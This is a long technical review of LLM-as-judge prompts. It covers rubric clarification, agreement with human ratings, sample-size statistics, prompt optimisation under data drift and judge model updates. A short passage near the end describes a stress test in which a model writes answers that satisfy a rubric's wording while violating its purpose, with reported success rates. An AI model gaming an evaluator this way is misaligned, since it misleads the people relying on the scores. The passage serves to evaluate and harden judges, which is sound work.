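On all three datasets, the judges agreed less with people when the editor rewrote the disputed clauses than when it rewrote the others. The differences were 0.022, 0.007 and 0.012, and all three intervals include zero, though the SummEval interval barely does. This is weak evidence that edits that make judges agree with each other are worse for agreement with people than arbitrary edits, and it gives no reason to think they are better.

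The SummEval result may also combine a small loss from the change of layout with a small gain from the clearer wording. Splitting the criteria into a list lowered τ by 0.021, and rewriting the disputed clauses then raised it by 0.014. Neither effect is certain, and the interval for the first, −0.047 to 0.003, includes zero.

### How much the result rules out

Han and Kim detected no change, but their result doesn't establish that there was none. They didn't run an equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is smaller than a limit chosen in advance.

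A large improvement on SummEval is unlikely, because the upper end of the interval is a gain of 0.021 in Kendall's τ. With that gain, the judges would put about one more pair of summaries in every hundred in the same order as the experts. A loss of up to 0.037 remains plausible. The interval is fairly wide because the test set had 320 summaries of only 20 articles.

A small improvement would have been almost impossible to see for another reason. The human agreement figures use the average of the five judges' scores, and averaging already cancels much of the judges' random disagreement. If r is the reliability of one judge, the reliability of the average of k judges is

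R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If α is used for r, then r on SummEval is 0.87 with the original criteria and 0.90 with the rewritten ones. If the rewriting had removed only random error, correlation with the human ratings should have been multiplied by √(0.90/0.87), a gain of less than 2%. That would raise τ from 0.501 to about 0.51, far too little for this experiment to detect. For a single judge, the same calculation gives a gain of about 6%. So people who rely on one judge might benefit more from clearer criteria than the main result suggests, although the formula is only a rough guide for α and τ.

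Three judges on the panel and the editor were Claude models, so the editor may have favoured wording that other Claude models interpret the same way. The judges from the other two companies were all small models. The editor rewrote each clause only once, and repeated editing, or an editor from another company, might produce different results.

### The judge already has its own idea of quality

The judge may already know from its training what words like "fluent" mean, so a better definition would change little. This may also be why criteria had a small effect in HPSS. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz et al., 2024) tested models of that time with prompts at three levels of detail. The shortest prompt asked only for the quality of the response, the next also named the criterion, and the longest also defined the criterion and described each score. The table gives average Pearson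 correlations with human ratings over eight datasets.

| Judge model | No criterion | Name only | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.269 | 0.310 | 0.313 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 |

GPT-4 Turbo gained 0.054 from the name of the criterion and almost nothing from the full rubric. Phi-3 did worse with the rubric than with the name alone. The two small models at the bottom gained the most from the rubric, perhaps because they interpreted the names less accurately.

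Murugadoss and colleagues also tested the model's perplexity, a measure that uses no instructions and is low when a text is predictable to the model. For the fluency of summaries, perplexity had a correlation of 0.430 with human ratings, compared with about 0.31 for each of the three prompts. Scoring text by its predictability can therefore match human ratings fairly well, even when the model is given no criterion.

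Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in essay grading. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, they had GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B grade student essays with two kinds of rubric, one for overall quality and one for separate qualities such as organisation and word choice. The rubrics measure slightly different things. For example, raters consider writing conventions under one but are told to disregard them under the other. The two sets of human grades had Kendall correlations of 0.59 to 0.68, depending on the essay question. GPT-4o's two sets had correlations of 0.75 to 0.84, so it may have applied much the same idea of a good essay both times. Part of the difference is simply because different people gave the two sets of human grades, while GPT-4o gave both of its own.

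A more direct test is to change what the criterion requires and see whether the verdict changes. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) reversed the meaning of HealthBench criteria while keeping the conversation and answer the same. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, changed its verdict for only 16.8% of answers by one model and 32.2% of answers by another. Nearly all the unchanged verdicts were "not met".

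Some of those repeated verdicts may still be correct. Suppose a criterion requires the answer to recommend seeing a doctor today, and its reversal requires the answer to advise against seeing a doctor. An answer that never mentions doctors meets neither, so a judge would be correct to reject both. Bagaria and colleagues checked by hand whether the reversed criteria were opposite in meaning, but an answer can still fail both criteria in a pair like this.

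Their other experiment avoids this problem. They kept the criterion fixed and gave the judge one answer written to meet it and one written to violate it. The judge got both right in 37.7% of 493 pairs, got both wrong in 17.8%, and gave both answers the same verdict in the rest. Coin tosses would get both right 25% of the time. Mistral-7B wrote the answers, and some probably didn't meet or violate the criterion as intended, but the judge was clearly poor at applying the criteria.

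Bagaria and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdict from the text of the criterion alone, without the answer. Its balanced accuracy was between 0.80 and 0.88, compared with 0.50 for guessing. This is weaker evidence against the judge than it seems, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. Answers will usually fail a criterion that requires the exact starting dose of a drug, whichever judge is used, and the classifier can learn that from the criterion's wording.

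There is good evidence that older and smaller judges often fell back on a general impression. That tendency explains Han and Kim's result less well, because their judges agreed much more after the disputed clauses changed, so they must have been responding to the new wording.

Murugadoss and colleagues also found that most of their models gave high marks to faulty reasoning when asked to rate whether a solution was logically correct. These models could not tell good reasoning from bad, however clearly the prompt defined it. GPT-4 Turbo's ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with the human ratings, compared with 0.34 for Llama 3 70B. Current models reason far better, so this problem should matter less now.

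### A clarification can settle on the wrong reading

Han and Kim favour another explanation, which is that the editor can't know which reading the annotators had in mind. Suppose a clause says "The summary should contain only important information." One judge might penalise only unneeded details, while another might also penalise missing facts. A short summary that leaves out a key point scores 4 under the first reading and 2 under the second.

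If three judges follow the first reading and two follow the second, their average score is 3.2. After the editor rewrites the clause to fit the first reading, all five judges give a 4.

| What the annotators meant | Their score | Error before rewriting | Error after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalise only unneeded details | 4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Penalise missing facts too | 2 | 1.2 | 2 |

If the annotators are equally likely to hold either reading, the average error is 1.0 both before and after the rewriting. The judges were split and now agree perfectly with each other, but on average they are no closer to people. Over many clauses, the rewrites that pick the annotators' reading and those that pick the other one would roughly cancel out.

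This explanation fits the SummEval pattern better than the others do, but Han and Kim didn't test it directly. To do so, they would have had to compare each rewritten clause with what the annotators meant.

Separate evidence suggests that LLM judges can share a view that people don't. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) had three people and five models, including GPT-4, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 4, score each of 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. The table gives the average Pearson correlation between two judges, between two people, and between a judge and a person.

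| Criterion | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |

On the first two criteria, the judges agreed with one another about as much as people did, but a judge and a person agreed much less. If judges differed from people only through random error, the last column should fall between the other two. The judges must instead have had something in common that the people lacked, perhaps because they learned from overlapping data. Adding judges to a panel doesn't remove a shared error, and Mukherjee and colleagues found that larger panels moved towards the judges' common view, not the human one.

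The gap was smaller for task quality, which concerns requirements that a rater can check. For this criterion, agreement between a judge and a person was 88% of the agreement between two people, compared with 58% and 66% for the other criteria. Judges may do better in English, since models tend to be weaker in languages such as Odia.

Mukherjee and colleagues also show how an unfair comparison can hide the gap. When they correlated each judge with the average of the three people's scores, the correlation for task quality rose from 0.418 to 0.519. That is higher than the correlation of 0.474 between two people, but only because an average is easier to match than one person's score. A fair comparison would measure judges and people against the same target.

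Judges can match people's preferences well even when they agree little with each other. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of producing a general rubric. The rubrics with the lowest inter-judge α (0.319) led judges to pick the answer people preferred 68.7% of the time, the highest figure in the comparison. The rubrics with the highest α (0.582) reached 68.2%. The accuracies are very close, and the low α may partly reflect criteria that applied to only 3% of questions, but choosing the rubrics with the highest α would still not have improved accuracy.

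### New requirements and longer prompts

An editor can also change what a criterion requires while trying to explain it. In *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had experts write 2,593 criteria for long research reports and decide whether reports met them. After a model expanded the criteria with qualifiers and examples, the LLM judge's macro F1 against the experts' decisions fell from 0.724 to 0.508, from 0.760 to 0.564 and from 0.721 to 0.528 for reports from three research systems.

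The experts' verdicts apparently stayed the same, so a judge that applied a new requirement would often contradict them. If the original criterion requires a report to mention a treatment's side effects, and the expanded one also requires it to say how common each is, a report can pass the first and fail the second. Han and Kim told their editor not to add requirements, and their one-pass rewrite did no detectable harm. The added requirements are therefore a more likely cause of the damage than having a model reword the text, though the two studies differ in many other ways. Surplus requirements also seem to have hurt prompts that models wrote from scratch.

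Length may also do some harm, since a judge given many requirements can miss some. Huynh and colleagues tested this by having judges score all criteria in one call or each in a separate call. In a third version, they kept the separate calls and added three scored examples and any available background. The table gives Kendall correlations with human ratings.

| Task and judge | All criteria in one call | Separate calls | Separate calls with examples |
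|---|---|---|---|
| Word choice in essays, GPT-4o | 0.439 | 0.452 | 0.554 |
| Word choice in essays, Llama-3.1-70B | 0.527 | 0.547 | 0.507 |
| Following instructions, GPT-4o | 0.167 | 0.464 | 0.471 |
| Following instructions, Llama-3.1-70B | 0.166 | 0.445 | 0.426 |

Asking each yes-or-no question in a separate call made a very large difference when judges assessed whether answers followed instructions. Judges that answered all the questions in one call leaned heavily towards "yes". The difference was much smaller for essays.

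But longer prompts sometimes worked better. GPT-4o's overall essay grades agreed better with human grades when the prompt included all 10 to 18 original examples than when it included three. For one essay question, cutting the examples to three lowered the correlation from 0.437 to 0.387. The original examples came with explanations of their scores, so they probably gave the judge useful information. On another question, where the examples had no explanations, cutting them raised the correlation from 0.629 to 0.644.

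Overload is a weak explanation for Han and Kim's result. They scored each quality in a separate call and rewrote at most five clauses per quality. A judge overloaded by the new text would also be unlikely to agree more with the other judges.

### When a judge inverts a negated criterion

Some criteria describe what a good answer must *not* do. The judge then has to turn "yes, it does this" into "no, it fails", and it can get this step wrong. Han and Kim found an example while checking their judges before the main experiment.

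The HealthBench criterion numbered C31 in the paper rewards a reply that doesn't seek more information from the user. Its first step asks whether the reply includes follow-up questions to get more context, and its second asks whether the reply states what further information would help. A "yes" means the reply fails that step, and the judge should mark the criterion as met only if the reply passes both.

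In the test, a user says that a clinic directory lists Desk Azure as the place to collect a printed visit summary, then asks where to collect it. The good reply is Desk Azure, while the bad reply asks which desk the directory lists and what document the user is collecting.

| | Good reply | Bad reply |
|---|---|---|
| Does it ask for more context? | No | Yes |
| Result of the first step | Pass | Fail |
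| Correct verdict | Met | Not met |
| Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict | Met | Met |
| GPT-6 Luna's verdict | Met | Met |

In its explanation for the bad reply, Haiku correctly wrote that the reply asks follow-up questions and should fail, but then concluded that "the criteria is met (meaning it fails the rubric requirement)". It gave the wrong final value, apparently because it took "met" to mean that the behaviour in the question was present. Luna, at its lowest reasoning setting, also gave the wrong value, but it returned only a score, so its reason is unknown.

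A mistake like this does more damage than random error. A judge that would be right on 80% of the cases under a criterion is right on only 20% if it always inverts its verdict. More detail about what counts as a follow-up question wouldn't help, because the judge already recognises one. A positive wording, such as "The reply answers without asking the user for more information", would remove one reversal, though nobody has tested it here.

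Looking for disagreement among judges won't reliably find such a criterion either, because if all the judges invert it, they agree perfectly with each other. Han and Kim's procedure selected five HealthBench criteria, but C31 was not among them, so its wording stayed the same.

This is one invented test case, so it can't show how often inversions happen. Bagaria and colleagues found that words such as "fail" and "not" were more common in criteria that their judge marked as not met. This may be a hint that negative wording matters more widely, but it could also mean that negatively worded criteria are harder to satisfy.

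### Noisy ratings can hide a real gain

If a clearer prompt would raise a judge's correlation with perfectly reliable human ratings by 0.05, the expected gain with real ratings would be 0.05 times the square root of their reliability. For story coherence in HANNA, where the reliability is 0.29, that is 0.05 × √0.29, or about 0.027. Detecting this smaller gain would take about three and a half times as many texts.

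Huynh and colleagues found that judges agree with people more when people agree with one another. On overall scores for following instructions, agreement with the judge was significantly higher when all three annotators had given the same score. For essays, the difference was significant on only one of the three questions. Texts that people agree about may also be easier to judge, so consistent labels are probably only part of the reason.

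Noise in the human ratings is a plausible explanation for HealthBench, where two physicians often gave opposite verdicts. It is less convincing for SummEval, where the experts reached an α of 0.71 in their final round. At that level, the average of three experts has a reliability of about 0.88, so a true gain of 0.05 would appear as 0.047. The experts had seen one another's scores, which could have raised α, but noise is still unlikely to have hidden a large improvement.

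### When better wording does help

Detailed criteria help the judge most when the name of a quality doesn't make clear what people were rating. The next table shows Murugadoss and colleagues' results for five of their datasets, averaged over the judge models.

| Dataset | Name of criterion only | Full rubric | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topical-Chat (chat replies) | 0.426 | 0.426 | 0.000 |
| SummEval (summaries) | 0.369 | 0.376 | 0.007 |
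| ROSCOE (step-by-step reasoning) | 0.349 | 0.392 | 0.043 |
| HANNA (stories) | 0.262 | 0.318 | 0.056 |
| TheNextChapter (stories) | 0.273 | 0.340 | 0.067 |

The story datasets include less common qualities, such as surprise and adherence to common sense, and the rubric has to specify how absurd a story must be to score a 2. Two of Han and Kim's three datasets are SummEval and Topical-Chat, where the rubric added almost nothing. Their experiment may therefore have tested clearer wording where it could help least.

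Short, concrete examples also tend to help. When Sharma and colleagues' experts added a few bracketed examples to each criterion, such as the name of a relevant study or policy, the judge's macro F1 rose by 1 to 4 percentage points. In Huynh and colleagues' essay tests, separate calls with examples and background gave GPT-4o a higher correlation than the original single call on all 13 qualities, though on one by only 0.002. For Llama, the same additions sometimes lowered the correlation. They also helped little on instruction following, where the examples answered different questions from the ones the judge had to score.

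Unlike disagreement between judges, human preferences can show which criteria people care about. Roy and colleagues first built a rubric from the criteria that most often distinguished two answers. Such a rubric could include length, because answers often differ in length even when people don't consistently prefer the longer one. They then kept only criteria on which the preferred answer usually scored higher. Accuracy on new pairs rose from 65.0% to 68.6%, averaged over three judges and four datasets, while inter-judge α fell from 0.531 to 0.499. The benefit still depended on the judge, and Qwen3-32B, the smallest of the three, did better with no rubric than with the improved one.

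## Choosing, testing and maintaining a prompt for a given judge

Judges can agree more with one another without agreeing more with people, so only human ratings can show whether a new prompt is an improvement. The procedure below combines steps from several studies. Nobody has tested it as a whole, but each step makes a particular mistake less likely.

1. Collect human ratings of texts like those the judge will score. Have at least two people rate some of the same texts, because their disagreement limits how well any judge can do.
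2. Split the texts into a development part and a test part, keeping everything from one source together. SummEval has 16 summaries of each article, and a prompt that happens to suit one article would otherwise do well in both parts.
3. Assemble several human-written prompts, including the guidelines the raters followed. Add a plain rewrite, in which a model clarifies the best of these prompts without adding requirements.
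4. Try every prompt on a few invented texts that are clearly good or clearly bad.
5. Generate or search for other candidates using only the development part. Choose the best candidate and the best human-written prompt there.
6. Score the test part with these two prompts, using the same judge and settings, and do this only once.
7. Report the difference in human agreement with a paired interval.

The fourth step takes little effort and catches faults that could be mistaken for the effects of a bad prompt. Before their main experiment, Han and Kim had every judge score 30 invented texts. At its lowest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Luna failed to rank the good texts above the bad ones. Gemini's batch service did not apply the required output format in any of the 20 trials of one setting. In a separate pilot, Claude Opus 5.5 ran out of space in 9 of 90 answers.

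It also helps to save every raw response. When Yang and colleagues had pairs of judges debate their verdicts, accuracy rose by up to 32 percentage points. But their program counted an unreadable first answer as a vote for option A, and they hadn't saved the responses, so they couldn't tell how much of the gain came from the debate.

Han and Kim calculated the paired interval with the cluster bootstrap. A program draws articles at random from the test part, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates human agreement for both prompts on this sample and subtracts one from the other. It repeats this 10,000 times, and the interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

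### Which method suits the available labels

| Human ratings | Suitable method | Requires model weights? |
|---|---|---|
| None | A published human-written prompt, adapted to the task | No |
| One | An inverse prompt, or a human-written prompt if that isn't possible | Yes, the base model's |
| About 100 | A choice among a few prompts, or a small search | No |
| Several hundred or more | A full search with a separate test part | No |

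An inverse prompt requires training on about 660,000 instructions, so it mainly suits people who plan to use one open-weight judge for many tasks. You can't tell from a single rating whether the prompt works. The evidence for using it is the average gains that Hong and colleagues found with small 2024 models.

A hundred ratings are enough to reject a terrible prompt but not to confirm a small gain. If half of them go into the test set and the scores from two prompts correlate at 0.7, the 95% interval extends about 0.19 either side of the measured difference between the prompts. A test of that size would detect a failure as bad as the one on XSUM, where the forward prompts trailed by nearly 0.3, but it couldn't confirm a gain of 0.05. Unless a new prompt wins by a wide margin, the human-written one is a reasonable default.

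Google's practical guide *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)* suggests starting with even fewer ratings, using 10 texts that should pass and 20 that should fail, some of them subtly. The extra failures give developers more chances to improve the rubric. But if the judge got 27 of the 30 right, the 95% interval for its accuracy would run from 74% to 97%. The set also has a far larger share of failures than many applications would, so the judge's accuracy in use may differ.

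### How many texts a comparison needs

With Qwen-2.5-7B as the judge, inverse prompts reached an average correlation of 0.484 and the best human-written prompts reached 0.436. To see how many texts are needed to detect a difference this large, suppose each figure came from its own independent sample of n texts.

Fisher's transformation converts a correlation r into a number whose standard error hardly depends on r:

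z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

This turns 0.484 into 0.528 and 0.436 into 0.467, a difference of 0.061. Each z has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3), so the difference has a standard error of √(2/(n − 3)). A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side. It just excludes zero when

1.96 × √(2 / (n − 3)) = 0.061

which gives n ≈ 2,070 for each prompt. Even then, the measured difference would fall short about half the time, simply by chance. An 80% chance of success takes about 4,230 texts per prompt.

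Scoring the same texts with both prompts lowers these numbers because much of the error cancels. If the test part happens to contain many texts with erratic human ratings, both correlations fall and the difference between them changes little. The standard error becomes

√(2(1 − c)h / (n − 3))

where c is the correlation between the two prompts' scores and h is a correction factor, about 1.2 here.

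| Design | Texts for the interval to just exclude zero | Texts for an 80% chance of excluding zero |
|---|---|---|
| Separate texts for each prompt | 2,070 each | 4,230 each |
| Same texts, c = 0.5 | 1,230 | 2,510 |
| Same texts, c = 0.7 | 760 | 1,550 |
| Same texts, c = 0.9 | 260 | 530 |

These figures are only illustrative. The two correlations are averages over five sets of texts, and the gap on individual sets ranged from 0.007 to 0.104. Spearman's correlation also has a slightly larger standard error than the formula assumes, which adds about 6% to the number of texts needed.

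A test needs even more texts when several come from the same source. SummEval's 1,600 summaries cover only 100 articles. If the errors on two summaries of the same article have a correlation of just 0.1, the full set provides about as much information as 640 unrelated summaries.

### Mistakes that make a prompt look better than it is

The most common mistake is to try many prompts on the test part and report the best. Suppose ten prompts all have a true correlation of 0.45, their scores correlate with one another at 0.7, and the test part has 200 texts. The best of the ten will score about 0.50 on average. That lead of 0.05 is entirely luck, but it is as large as the inverse prompts' average gain. Anyone who tests several prompts on the same data should also correct for the number of comparisons. Yang and colleagues ran 18 tests comparing a judge with the next one in its family, and only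 two differences remained significant after correction.

A weak human-written baseline can inflate the gain just as much. On SummEval, the prompts that Wen and colleagues found for GPT-4o-mini beat the MT-Bench prompt by 31% but the strongest human design by only 6%.

Running a prompt search with a single random seed doesn't show how much the result depends on luck. Wen and colleagues used three seeds with Qwen2.5-14B but only one with GPT-4o-mini, because of the cost. When they used OPRO to find a prompt for Qwen to judge the coherence of chat replies, the resulting correlation had a standard deviation of 0.071 across the three seeds, so one lucky run could look like a real improvement.

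The judge's own answers can also vary between runs. In Han and Kim's repeated runs on SummEval, GPT-6 Luna gave a different score to the same summary 25% of the time, compared with 2% for Claude Haiku 4.5. With a judge as variable as Luna, it makes sense to score the test part several times and average the results.

Agreement between judges, or between repeated verdicts from one judge, isn't evidence of accuracy either. Yang and colleagues took several verdicts from Qwen3-1.7B on each pair of answers in LLMBar. A single verdict was right 46.3% of the time and the majority of five was right 48.2% of the time, both slightly worse than guessing. The verdicts agreed so often because they had nearly all their errors in common.

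Testing a prompt on ordinary texts also doesn't reveal how easily someone could exploit it. This matters if developers use the scores to train or select a model, since the model may learn to satisfy the rubric's wording. Roy and colleagues tested this by having one model write answers that should score well under a criterion while violating its purpose. A second model, which didn't see the scores, checked whether each high-scoring answer was a real violation. These attacks succeeded 46.4% of the time, and revising the criteria lowered this to 36.0%. Inter-judge α barely changed, from 0.531 to 0.519, so the improvement could not be seen from α alone.

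### When the texts change

A prompt can become less accurate even if nobody changes it or the judge, for example because users start asking different questions or the share of bad answers rises. Kleinkop and colleagues call the resulting loss of agreement with humans "judge drift" and tested whether repeated prompt optimisation could correct it.

The texts came from FairBotBench, a set of 600 German and English shopping conversations with human ratings of bias, toxicity and personalisation. GPT-5.4-nano and a compressed version of Gemma 4 scored conversation turns on a scale of 1 to 5, in streams of 500 turns. After turns 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417, a program tried to improve the prompt using human ratings from earlier turns.

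Two of the five optimisers, GEPA and SIMBA, were described earlier and revise the prompt based on what the judge did. Rubric Synthesis has GPT-5.4 write twelve rubrics, six new and six revised from the current one, and keeps whichever works best, which may be the current one. The other two optimisers leave the instructions unchanged and search for a good set of scored examples. Simulated annealing makes random changes to the set, while a tree-structured Parzen estimator uses earlier results to estimate which sets are promising.

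Different settings and combinations of these optimisers gave 23 configurations. On streams without a shift, SIMBA followed by Rubric Synthesis had the lowest average error with GPT-5.4-nano, about 0.48 points, and SIMBA alone had the lowest with Gemma 4, about 0.50. Kleinkop and colleagues found that only two configurations, both versions of Rubric Synthesis, were efficient with both judges, meaning that no other configuration achieved a lower error with fewer tokens.

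The drift test used six configurations per judge, and the distribution of human scores changed abruptly after turn 214. The table shows the median error in one of the three kinds of stream. The percentages compare this error with that of the original G-Eval prompt, which stayed the same throughout. A negative percentage means the optimised prompt did worse.

| Judge and optimiser | Turns 164–214 | Turns 215–265 | Turns 266–417 | Turns 418–500 |
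|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano, Rubric Synthesis (medium) | 0.36 (+55%) | 1.10 (−78%) | 1.33 (−106%) | 0.44 (+36%) |
| GPT-5.4-nano, GEPA then example search | 0.37 (+57%) | 0.58 (+14%) | 0.51 (+24%) | 0.52 (+19%) |
| Gemma 4, Rubric Synthesis (large) | 0.44 (+51%) | 1.01 (−22%) | 1.18 (−20%) | 0.50 (+42%) |
| Gemma 4, SIMBA (medium) | 0.37 (+53%) | 0.60 (+29%) | 0.50 (+47%) | 0.38 (+52%) |

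Just after the shift, the rubrics did much worse than an unoptimised prompt. Kleinkop and colleagues suggest that the rubrics had become too specialised to the earlier texts. But the drop depended on the kind of shift. In another kind of stream, all six configurations for GPT-5.4-nano increased their lead over the original prompt. By the last 83 turns, every configuration in the experiment had a lower median error than the original prompt.

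Oddly, the rubrics got even worse after the optimisation at turn 265, 51 turns after the shift, possibly because of how the program chose its data. It wrote new prompts using the turns since the last optimisation, but compared them on the batch before that. At turn 265, the comparison therefore used turns 96 to 163, all from before the shift, so a rubric that suited the new texts could easily lose. The optimisation at turn 417 used newer turns for the comparison, and the error then fell sharply. When updating a prompt after a change, it therefore makes sense to include recent texts in the comparison.

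In a smaller test with GPT-5.4-nano, Kleinkop and colleagues started an optimisation whenever the average error over recent turns passed a threshold. With a window of 20 turns and a threshold of 0.4 points, the overall error with Rubric Synthesis was 0.47, compared with 0.53 on the fixed schedule. With GEPA, it was 0.49, compared with 0.59 (0.55 in the main results). Even the optimised judges averaged an error above 0.4, so the rule must have triggered very often. Much of the gain may therefore come from optimising more often rather than from detecting the shift.

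All these results come from one dataset, with three runs per condition. The program also received an averaged human rating for every turn immediately, whereas a real service might get ratings for only a few conversations, days later. The original prompt was a weak baseline. It covered only bias, and its steps involved comparing several inputs, although the judge received just one. Fixing these faults by hand might have produced some of the same improvement.

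### When the judge model changes

A model update can alter the scores as much as a change in the texts. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) kept two prompts, UMBRELA and EXAM, fixed while they replaced the judge with newer versions. UMBRELA has the judge grade relevance directly, and EXAM uses a list of questions that the document should answer. The table shows how often the judge's grade, on a scale from 0 to 3, exactly matched the human one.

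| Update | UMBRELA | EXAM |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | 55.8% to 35.6% | 39.0% to 45.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash | 42.7% to 47.6% | 44.8% to 52.2% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash | 45.0% to 46.7% | 52.6% to 52.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen3-8B | 58.1% to 42.8% | 47.9% to 15.2% |
| Qwen3-8B to Qwen3.5-9B | 42.8% to 36.1% | 15.2% to 56.4% |

The same update could help one prompt and hurt the other. After the move to GPT-5 Mini, nearly half of the correct UMBRELA grades became wrong. Yu and colleagues describe the loss as 28% of the correct grades, but their other figures show that it must be 28% of all grades. The correlation with human grades fell much less, from 0.609 to 0.557. Much of the damage seems to come from a change in how strictly the judge grades, which matters less to someone who only needs a ranking.

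They recommend checking the prompt against human grades after every update. They didn't write new prompts for the new models, so it isn't clear how much of the loss a better prompt would recover.

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had successive versions of three open-weight models score research proposals. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it wrote a different explanation for each. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning restored only some of the variation in scores. The standard deviation rose from 0.31 to 0.53, which was still at least 42% below the previous version's.

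They propose a test of about 200 calls before switching to a new version. Both versions score a fixed set of texts that includes clearly good and clearly flawed ones, and the checks run in this order:

| Check | Warning sign | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Can the new judge still tell texts apart? | More than half the scores are identical, or good and flawed texts score almost the same | Don't use it |
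| Has the order changed? | The versions agree less with each other than each does with itself on a second run | Rescore everything or keep the old version |
| Has the judge become stricter or more lenient? | More than 10% of texts move across the pass mark | Adjust the scores |

A small test can underestimate how much a new judge changes the results. In a test of 48 proposals, 12.5% crossed the pass mark when GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4. On a much larger set, 33% did, and adjusting the scores reduced this to 19%. These checks mostly compare the new judge with the old one, so human ratings are still needed to decide which is better.

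Companies sometimes update a model without telling its users. If the average score of a chatbot's answers then falls, its developers can't tell whether the chatbot got worse or the judge became stricter. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) solves this by having the judge regularly rescore a fixed set of human-rated texts. Since those texts never change, a shift in their scores must come from the judge or its prompt.

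Frequent checks make a false alarm more likely, because each run of a test with a 5% false-alarm rate is another chance for one. When Li repeated an ordinary test after every new score, it gave a false alarm on 75% of the streams of scores in which nothing had changed.

Li's method instead works like a series of bets that the judge has changed. It starts with a total of 1. With scores on a scale from 0 to 1, each rescored text gives g = (judge's score − human score + 1) / 2. To detect a stricter judge, the method multiplies the total by

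1 + λ(q − g)

where q is the average of g at the start and λ is the size of the bet. If the judge hasn't changed, this multiplier averages 1, and the total has at most a 1 in 40 chance of ever reaching 40, however often anyone looks. A second total detects a more lenient judge, so the overall risk of a false alarm is at most 5%.

Suppose the judge matched human scores on average at the start, so q is 0.5. After an update, it scores every text 0.2 too low, which makes g 0.4. With λ = 1, each text multiplies the total by 1.1, so the total passes 40 after 39 texts. Real scores vary more, so detection usually takes longer. In Li's tests, the method detected a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs.

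However, a fixed set can't reveal the kind of drift that Kleinkop and colleagues studied, because the judge would score the old texts as before while making mistakes on the new ones. Detecting this drift requires people to keep rating a sample of recent texts.
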